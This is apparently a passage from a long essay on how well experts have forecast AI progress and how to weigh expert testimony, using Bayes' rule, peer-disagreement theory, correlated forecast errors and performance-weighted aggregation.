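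One event can't show that a group makes bad forecasts, because about one in ten events given a 10% chance of happening early should happen early. The Brier score here also ignores how far off the predicted date was. An expert who was sure that AI would solve such a problem in 2039 gets the same score as one who was sure of 2026.

Milestones that have already been reached are also a biased sample for judging forecasts. If someone in 2016 forecast an achievement for 2033 and it came in 2020, the error is visible at once, but if it won't come until 2050, nobody will know the forecast was wrong until after 2033. A list of achievements therefore tends to make forecasts look too late. It is fairer to compare the number of events forecasters expected by a certain date with the number that occurred by then.

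Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes for the milestones in their 2019 survey and the 2016 one. The 2016 respondents had expected about 3.9 of these milestones by the start of 2022, and two occurred. The 2019 respondents had expected about 1.7, and one occurred. Both groups expected more milestones than occurred, though neither difference was statistically significant.

The two milestones that did occur came earlier than forecast, so on their own they would have given the opposite impression. In 2016 the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of beating top players at poker by mid-2021 and of mastering a set of Atari video games by late 2033. AI systems did these things in 2019 and 2020. Respondents forecast when each milestone would be feasible, but the count included only announced achievements, so some of the missing milestones may have been feasible but not attempted.

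The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters failed to change each other's views, offers a better test because its participants answered a fixed set of questions with definite deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 169 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

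Both groups also underestimated progress in AI, including on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. They overestimated improvements in climate technology, so their mistakes about AI do not seem to come from a general reluctance to expect technical progress. The specialists came from several fields, and the comparison doesn't show whether older AI specialists did better or worse than younger ones.

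LEAP's experts later made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes forecasts from late 2025 for a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the post pointed out that it had solved only five of 15 problems, so a few lucky successes could have changed the score a lot.

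*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they had expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd also judged that his own 2025 forecasts had underestimated progress.

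Optimists did worse on another scorecard, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). In September 2026 it listed five prominent public forecasts that had come due. Only one, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had proved correct. The four failures included Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by about 2021.

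The two scorecards differ partly because the ledger covers the most prominent forecasts, which tend to be bold, and counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd treats a delay of a few months as a small error. A forecaster can therefore often get dates wrong and still judge the pace of progress better than people who expected much less. Five hand-picked forecasts are too few to rank anyone.

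### AI's founders and experts with one big idea

Experts have not always underestimated AI. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects failed forecasts, several of them by founders of the field.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines will be able to do any human work within 20 years |
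| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved within a generation |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine will have average human general intelligence in three to eight years |

A computer did beat the world chess champion, but it took 39 years rather than ten. Minsky later disputed the last quotation, which came from a magazine interview. The archive is anonymous. It lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often the founders were wrong. It does show that some of the most eminent people in AI expected far too much.

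All three had built their careers on symbolic AI and overestimated how far it would go. They may have overrated the approach because they had invested in it or, more simply, because they had seen rapid early success and expected it to continue. Attachment to a paradigm can make researchers too confident about AI while that paradigm is dominant and too doubtful once another has replaced it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, studied commitment to a single idea among experts on politics and economics. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. He borrowed the names *hedgehogs* for experts who explain most events with one big idea and *foxes* for those who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily.

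Experts who relied on a single big idea ("hedgehogs") made worse forecasts than those who drew on many ("foxes"), especially about the distant future and within their own speciality. Hedgehogs were good at explaining why new facts fitted their theory, and they tended to give extreme probabilities. Professional status and experience made almost no difference to accuracy. If the same is true in AI, researchers' attachment to a single idea should predict their accuracy better than their seniority does.

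This result may not apply unchanged to AI. Political events often have many causes, whereas AI progress in recent years has followed a few persistent trends. A hedgehog whose one big idea was that larger neural networks would keep improving would have done well, while superforecasters, who tend to think like foxes, have predicted slower progress than occurred. But Simon would have looked equally far-sighted if symbolic AI had kept succeeding, so the recent record may show only that one group of hedgehogs had the right idea for this period. Tetlock's hedgehogs also made some bold forecasts that came true, along with many that failed.

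### Accuracy by seniority or school

No published dataset appears to score AI forecasts by the forecasters' seniority or by the school in which they trained. The closest studies compare specialists with superforecasters, or one profession with another. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that too few of the field's forecasts have been settled to judge how reliable its forecasters are. They also observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often disagree about timelines and risk.

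The AI Impacts surveys could support a first attempt at comparing accuracy by career stage. In 2023, each narrower task received about 250 forecasts. In its comparison of HLMI forecasts, the survey team knew how long respondents had been in the field for about one in eight of them. At that rate, each task would have about 30 usable forecasts, or about 15 each for the senior and junior halves. Pooling many tasks would help, but less than the number of tasks suggests, because one advance in language models can resolve the forecasts for several tasks at once.

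LEAP is better placed to answer the question because it follows the same experts over time and asks questions that resolve soon. To test the claim about outdated training, its organisers would also have to record when each expert trained and in which methods, and recruit enough people from the symbolic tradition to allow a comparison. They would need results from periods of slow progress as well, because if AI keeps advancing quickly, accuracy scores will favour whichever group expects the most progress, whatever its reasons.

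A reliable ranking of forecasters on short-term questions might not show whose timelines to trust. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between people's forecasts for individual milestones and their forecasts for human-level AI. Someone who correctly predicts next year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into when machines will do every task. Estimates of extinction risk are even harder to test, because nobody would be left to score them after an extinction, and the absence of one so far is compatible with both a low estimate and a fairly high one.

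## How much weight to give a view whose origin is known

Someone who learns that a critic of deep learning spent thirty years on symbolic AI may conclude that the criticism is wrong. This would be the *genetic fallacy*, the error of rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, illustrates it with the argument that smoking bans are wrong because Nazi Germany had one. Overwhelming evidence shows that smoking is harmful, whatever anyone's ideology, so the history of the bans has no bearing on their merits.

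### When origin is evidence

The origin of a belief matters when it shows how reliable the belief is. The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People who trust its moves cannot check all the positions it has examined, so they rely on what they know about how the program searches.

*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) explains that a good origin is usually stronger evidence for a belief than a bad origin is against it. If someone with good eyesight believes that a cat is on the mat because they saw it from a few feet away in daylight, the belief is very probably true. But a belief that came from wishful thinking isn't necessarily false, and neither is one that came from a toy that answers yes or no at random, since the toy is right half the time. A bad origin removes a reason to accept the belief, and counts against it only if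 the process behind it produces more false beliefs than true ones, which Klement thinks is rare.

These distinctions follow from Bayes' rule. A speaker's statement multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times more likely the speaker is to make that statement if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a critic has a 90% chance of saying that language models have a certain limit if the limit is real, and an 80% chance if it is not. Hearing the critic say so multiplies the odds that the limit is real by 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, which moves a listener who thought the limit as likely as not from 50% to only about 53%. The critic has a 10% chance of staying silent if the limit is real and a 20% chance if it is not, so silence would halve the odds and move the same listener from 50% to about 33%. Listeners learn most from such a predictable speaker when the speaker does something unexpected.

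The factor applies only to an assertion made without support. If the critic also offers an argument or a test, listeners have to judge that on its merits. Minsky and Papert led a rival school, but their proof that a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or is valid. Williams reported that Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that proof, but this stopped mattering once several proof checkers had accepted every step.

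A speaker's motives still matter because they can affect what the speaker leaves out. A critic might try a model on twenty tasks and publish only the three it failed, and a company might publish only the successes. Every published result could be accurate while the overall impression is wrong. Motives also matter when outsiders cannot repeat a test, as with results from an unreleased model.

### Testimony against interest and changes of mind

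Statements that go against the speaker's interest can move the odds much further. Suppose the head of an AI company has a 30% chance of publicly admitting a limit in its models if the limit is real and a 3% chance if it is not. The admission multiplies the odds that the limit is real by 10, which takes a listener from 50% to 91%.

Some evidence from medicine links funding to researchers' conclusions. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may mainly sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising, which would explain part of the gap without any bias. Either way, a favourable conclusion from a company's study is less surprising than an unfavourable one.

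Listeners often cannot tell which statements go against an AI company's interest. A chief executive who warns that AI could be catastrophic invites regulation and may frighten customers. But the warning also makes the company's products seem powerful, and strict rules might hurt smaller competitors more. A listener who cannot tell whether the warning hurts or helps the company overall should not treat it as an admission against the company's interest.

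Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, argues that people have more reason to reconsider their view when someone who disagrees with them used to share it than when the two have always disagreed. The person who changed their mind has probably thought about the question for longer, taken both sides seriously and corrected a mistake. Admitting an error is also unpleasant and can damage a reputation, so it suggests that the person cares about the truth. Woodard gives little or no weight to changes explained by social pressure or opportunism. Bennington (2021), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, takes a similar view of how laypeople should treat experts, giving weight to an expert's change of mind when it seems to rest on evidence and the expert seems free of cognitive bias.

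Hinton and Bengio meet much of this standard. Both named the systems that changed their minds, and both had to accept that their life's work might do great harm. But both say they were long badly wrong about the pace of AI, so their change of mind is a reason to examine their arguments but doesn't guarantee better judgement.

The number of people who change their minds in the other direction also matters. Woodard retells an ancient story in which someone asked the sceptic Arcesilaus why pupils left every other school for that of Epicurus, but never left Epicurus. He answered that a man can become a eunuch but a eunuch cannot become a man. When people convert in only one direction, the truth of the view they adopt is only one possible explanation. A fair count of AI researchers who changed their minds would include those who gradually became less worried, though such a change is much less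 newsworthy than a pioneer's alarm.

### Disagreement between equals

Researchers who disagree are often similarly able and have read the same papers. Philosophers call such people *epistemic peers* and dispute how far each should move towards the other's view.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the *equal weight view*. He counts someone as your peer if, before considering a question, you think the two of you would be equally likely to be right if you disagreed. He argues that you should still think so after you do disagree. To show why, he imagines two friends who watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them is 70% confident that she is right each time they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that she is the better judge, which Elga considers absurd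 because nobody ever told her who had won a race.

Giving two views equal weight does not always mean settling halfway between them. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably trust her own answer, because before doing the sum she would have expected any answer that struck her as crazy to be wrong. Neither friend would have this reason to trust their own answer if each found the other's crazy and each had been right equally often in past disputes of this kind.

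Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores how good the original evidence was. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person correctly says 20%, and a peer who misread the evidence says 80%. If they average their answers, both end at 50%, as though their first answers had been equally reasonable. Worse, suppose the evidence supports 30% and two peers say 70% and 90%. If they average their answers, they seem justified in believing 80%, though nothing supports that figure. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, what they should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on who believes what.

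Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, replies that compromising is the right response to the disagreement, which is only one piece of evidence, and does not repair earlier mistakes. The person who wrongly said 80% has another reason to lower their estimate, since the original evidence never supported it. The disagreement also gives the person who correctly said 20% a reason for doubt, though a misleading one. Christensen compares this to a drug trial in which someone who may have taken a pill that secretly impairs algebra should be less sure of their algebra, whether or not they made a mistake.

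Christensen also defends a principle he calls *Independence*: when deciding how much weight to give an opponent's opinion, people should set aside their own reasoning about the disputed question. Otherwise anyone could dismiss any number of experts by saying, "I am right, so they are wrong."

A charge that attachment to a paradigm has distorted someone's judgement needs evidence other than the view in dispute. Suppose a deep learning researcher says that a critic's symbolic training has distorted his judgement, and the only sign of distortion is that he doubts language models. This assumes that his doubts are mistaken, which is what the two are arguing about. The researcher would have better evidence if the critic had named ten tasks that networks would not manage within five years and they had managed nine. The same objection applies to calling enthusiasts naive when the only evidence is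 their enthusiasm.

Philosophers have not settled whether Independence is correct. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to it and defends a revised version. *More Hope for Conciliationism* argues that people should probably move towards their peers' views if evidence of their own fallibility should affect their beliefs at all, but leaves open whether it should.

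Even if the equal weight view is right, it may require little deference between the two AI camps. Elga observes that people on opposite sides of a political dispute disagree about many connected questions. Someone who thinks a friend is wrong about most of these will not expect her to be right about the next one, however clever she is, and so does not count her as a peer. A symbolic researcher and a connectionist may likewise disagree about what counts as reasoning, which tests measure it and whether past failures are a guide to the future. If they set all of that aside, they may have no basis for judging each other. The equal weight view then requires researchers to defer most to people who already share most of their opinions. Elga accepts this, but adds that his view still requires far more deference than people usually show.

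### How a layperson can choose between experts

Most people who want to know whether AI is dangerous have less expertise than the researchers debating it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between two experts: the arguments they offer, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and what colleagues say about their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

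Laypeople usually cannot check technical arguments, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. The first may know the subject better. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the listener judges the expert rather than the argument. It is unreliable, since a practised speaker can seem better informed than a hesitant one who is right. Hinton, LeCun and Marcus have all defended their views in public for years, so they are unlikely to differ much in polish.

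Credentials do little to settle the matter either. The three researchers who shared a Turing Award for work on training neural networks disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI, and that work did not involve forecasting what society will do with the networks.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best guide. A layperson who cannot answer a technical question can often tell later who answered it correctly, because many such questions become easy with time. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to see. Similarly, a layperson in 2023 could not judge whether AI would soon solve a famous mathematical problem, but can now look up who expected it. There is no such record for extinction or the arrival of HLMI.

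*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves, but it also challenges the idea that they can reliably reach a better justified opinion by assessing the experts. A layperson may sometimes have to stay undecided and ask what would be sensible to do if either expert were right.

### Discounting both sides

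Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines when we can discount an opponent as biased. A promising approach is to show that some factor tends to bias judgements of this kind, that it applies to this person, and that nothing known about the person counteracts it. He borrows an example from Christensen: a man at a school music contest insists that Aksel played best, and turns out to be Aksel's father. Most listeners would discount his opinion. But if he were also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism, being Aksel's father would no longer be enough to dismiss his opinion.

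Accusations of age bias often lack support, because surveys have found no clear link between AI researchers' seniority and their timelines. Research in other fields provides better evidence that financial interest biases people's views, but in AI it is often unclear which way that interest would push them. Most facts that people cite as signs of a speaker's bias also suggest that the speaker may have relevant knowledge.

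| Fact about the speaker | Bias it might cause | Knowledge it might bring |
|---|---|---|
| Long career in an older method | Underrating newer methods | Memory of earlier booms that failed |
| Career spent entirely in deep learning | Overrating deep learning | Close experience of how networks behave |
| Salary or shares from an AI company | Overrating its products, or playing down their dangers | Access to unreleased systems |
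| A company built on a rival approach | Underrating language models | Experience of tasks they do badly |
| Membership of a safety community | Overrating catastrophic risk | Long study of how AI could go wrong |
| Public reputation as a sceptic | Reluctance to admit that AI has improved | Practice at finding flaws in impressive results |

Scrutinizing the origins of only one side's views can produce a strong opinion from evenly balanced testimony. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a limit is real. A critic tells her it is, and a company researcher tells her it isn't. If she takes both at face value, each statement shifts the odds by a factor of 4 in opposite directions, and she stays at 50%. If she reduces only the critic's factor, to 1.125, because of his training, the odds become 1.125 ÷ 4, or a probability of about 22%. If she also reduces the researcher's factor to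 1.125 because of his shares in the company, she returns to 50%.

Symmetrical discounting means applying the same standard to both sides, though the resulting discounts can differ. Someone whose shares would lose millions of dollars if a claim were false has a stronger interest in the outcome than someone who once published a paper on the other side. People tend to think they are less biased than others, so a researcher who discounts opponents' views because of their background should ask whether a stranger would discount the researcher's views as much. When both sides' assertions count for little, the listener has to rely on arguments and tests.

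### Why counting heads misleads

AI researchers seldom reach their opinions independently, so asking many of them may not make up for the unreliability of each one. Elga agrees that when 99 peers have got the same answer to a sum, someone who got a different one should give way, but those peers worked independently.

Goldman shows that when one expert agrees with another, the second opinion adds evidence only if the second expert could have caught the first one's mistake. Suppose the first expert's opinion triples the odds of a claim. If the second expert would follow the first 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the second opinion multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1 and adds nothing. If the second expert checks the reasoning, and would agree 80% of the time if the claim is true but only 40% if it is false, the second opinion doubles the odds.

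Coady answers in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, if thousands of careful people separately chose to follow the same expert, their choice would be some evidence that the expert is good, even if none of them checked a particular claim.

For numerical forecasts, a simple formula measures how much is lost. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate, each makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has variance

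(σ² ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With independent forecasters, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ² ÷ *n*. Correlated forecasters are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent forecasters is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 4.8. Asking 1,000 people would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 5 here.

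A minority can deserve more weight than a majority if its members' errors are less correlated. Ninety members of a close community whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent forecasters, while ten scattered researchers with a correlation of 0.05 are worth about seven. This comparison assumes that members of both groups are equally accurate as individuals, which outsiders rarely know.

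The correlation in the formula is between forecasters' errors, not their opinions. Forecasters can agree because they are all right, and people who disagree about dates can still share a mistake, such as trusting the same flawed benchmark. Nobody can measure the correlation well without many settled forecasts, but a shared source is a clue. Several of the revised timelines of November 2026 relied on the same METR estimate, so they should count as far fewer separate forecasts than were published.

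Goldman also warns of biases that affect a whole field, for instance if its members habitually exaggerate their results to attract funding. If every AI researcher shares an error, surveying more of them will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. People outside the field, such as economists or superforecasters, can help if their errors are different, even when they know less about AI.

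### Weighting by past accuracy

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to give everyone equal weight. The main alternative gives more weight to people who have done well on questions with known answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, set out the best-known version in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*.

In Cooke's method, experts answer the questions of interest along with a set of test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a central estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. The organisers then calculate two scores. *Calibration* measures how well the expert's stated probabilities match what happened. *Information* measures how narrow the ranges are, since an expert could catch most answers by giving enormous ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to

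calibration × information,

and organisers can give no weight to anyone whose calibration is too poor.

The choice of weights can change the combined forecast considerably. Suppose three experts put the probability of a milestone at 10%, 40% and 70%. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 40%. If their scores give them weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, it is 58%. Most of the forecast then depends on the third expert, which is an improvement only if that expert's score reflects skill.

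Abigail Colson and Cooke compared weighting by performance with equal weighting in 2017, using 33 studies. To make the comparison fair, they set the weights with some of the test questions and scored the forecasts on others. Weighting by performance did better in 26 of the studies on a measure that combined calibration and information. But its advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting did better on calibration alone.

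About ten test questions are enough to reveal serious overconfidence. An expert whose 90% ranges are accurate has less than a 0.2% chance of getting five or fewer of ten answers within those ranges, so someone who scores that low is almost certainly overconfident. But the same expert would score seven or fewer about 7% of the time, so a score of seven could be bad luck. Small differences in skill take far more questions to detect. It takes about 350 independent yes-or-no questions to have a good chance of telling a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time.

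Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy is harder in AI, because a single new model can settle dozens of questions at once. The questions used to test forecasters should also resemble the ones they are being asked to forecast. Questions about next year's benchmarks may be a good basis for weighting forecasts of the year after, but there is no comparable set for human-level AI or extinction. For those topics, it may be better to weight forecasts equally, adjusting for shared sources, because this at least does not reward luck on a different kind of question.

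### The value of persistent minorities

A person who persists with an unpopular approach may be a poor judge of whether it will work but still be valuable to the field. As the philosopher Philip Kitcher explained in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), a field in which every scientist worked on the most promising approach would have nothing to fall back on if that approach failed.

Suppose 100 researchers working on the leading approach would have a 70% chance of solving a problem. If ten of them switched to a rival approach, those ten would have a 15% chance, and the remaining ninety would still have a 68% chance. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.32 × 0.85, or about 73%. The field does better by dividing its effort, even if everyone agrees that the rival will probably fail.

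Kitcher argued that ambition can help bring about this division. If the credit for a solution goes to one researcher, and everyone working on the same approach has an equal chance of getting it, each of the 90 has about a 0.8% chance and each of the ten has a 1.5% chance. Someone who cares only about fame would choose the less promising approach.

Kevin Zollman reached a related conclusion with computer simulations in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). His simulated scientists repeatedly use whichever of two methods currently looks better and share their results with some colleagues. If the better method has an unlucky start, everyone may drop it, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that a community avoids this more often if its members share results with fewer colleagues or start with firmer opinions. If they do both, the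 community may stay divided for too long.

His example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study was wrong, probably because it used an unsuitable stain. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea, which turned out to be right. If a few stubborn researchers had kept pursuing it after 1954, they might have saved decades.

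The example was chosen because the minority was right. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that limiting communication helps Zollman's simulated scientists only when the problem is hard, for instance when the two methods are almost equally good and each scientist has little data. When the evidence is clearer, sharing it widely works better. AI researchers might be in either situation, depending on the question.

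In Zollman's simulations, scientists work on whatever they believe is best, so a minority approach survives only if some of them hold their beliefs stubbornly. Real researchers can work on an approach they doubt, as someone in 1975 could have worked on neural networks while giving them only a 20% chance of success. The field then benefits from their persistence without a distorted forecast. But this may be difficult to sustain, because working for decades on something that will probably fail takes unusual motivation, and a funder may prefer an applicant who promises success. A researcher's choice of programme is therefore weak evidence of what probability she would give in private, and a public statement made while seeking money may not be much stronger evidence.

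### Practices a field could adopt

Survey organisers could report results by career stage and by the methods respondents trained in. This would test claims about attachment that people now support by pointing to famous individuals. The main objection is that the groups would be small. Dividing 300 respondents into four career stages and three traditions gives an average of 25 people per group, and a result of 50% in a group of that size has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Small groups can also make senior respondents identifiable. Researchers may not fit one tradition, and people could use the published results to dismiss a whole generation. Publishing estimates with their uncertainty and pooling several years of surveys would reduce some of these problems.

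Standing panels that answer scored questions would build the track records Goldman recommends. LEAP already does much of this and could add questions about training. A scoring rule such as the Brier score gives panellists a reason to state their real probabilities, because any other answer worsens their expected score. But a prize for the best forecaster can undo this, since someone who wants to finish first out of 100 has a reason to give extreme answers and hope to get lucky. Panellists who do badly may also leave, which makes the panel look better than it was. Organisers can only score questions that have clear answers, which may draw attention away from more important questions that don't.

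Researchers could make it easier to apply the same standard to everyone by disclosing their shares, funding and other commitments whenever they make public claims about AI. But disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

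Funders could reserve a small share of their money for approaches that most of the field considers unpromising, and separately ask applicants to estimate their chances of success. They would have to promise not to penalise low estimates, or applicants would learn to inflate them. Choosing which approaches to support would also be difficult, because the field's leading researchers may favour rivals that resemble their own work, while outsiders may struggle to tell a neglected idea from a hopeless one.
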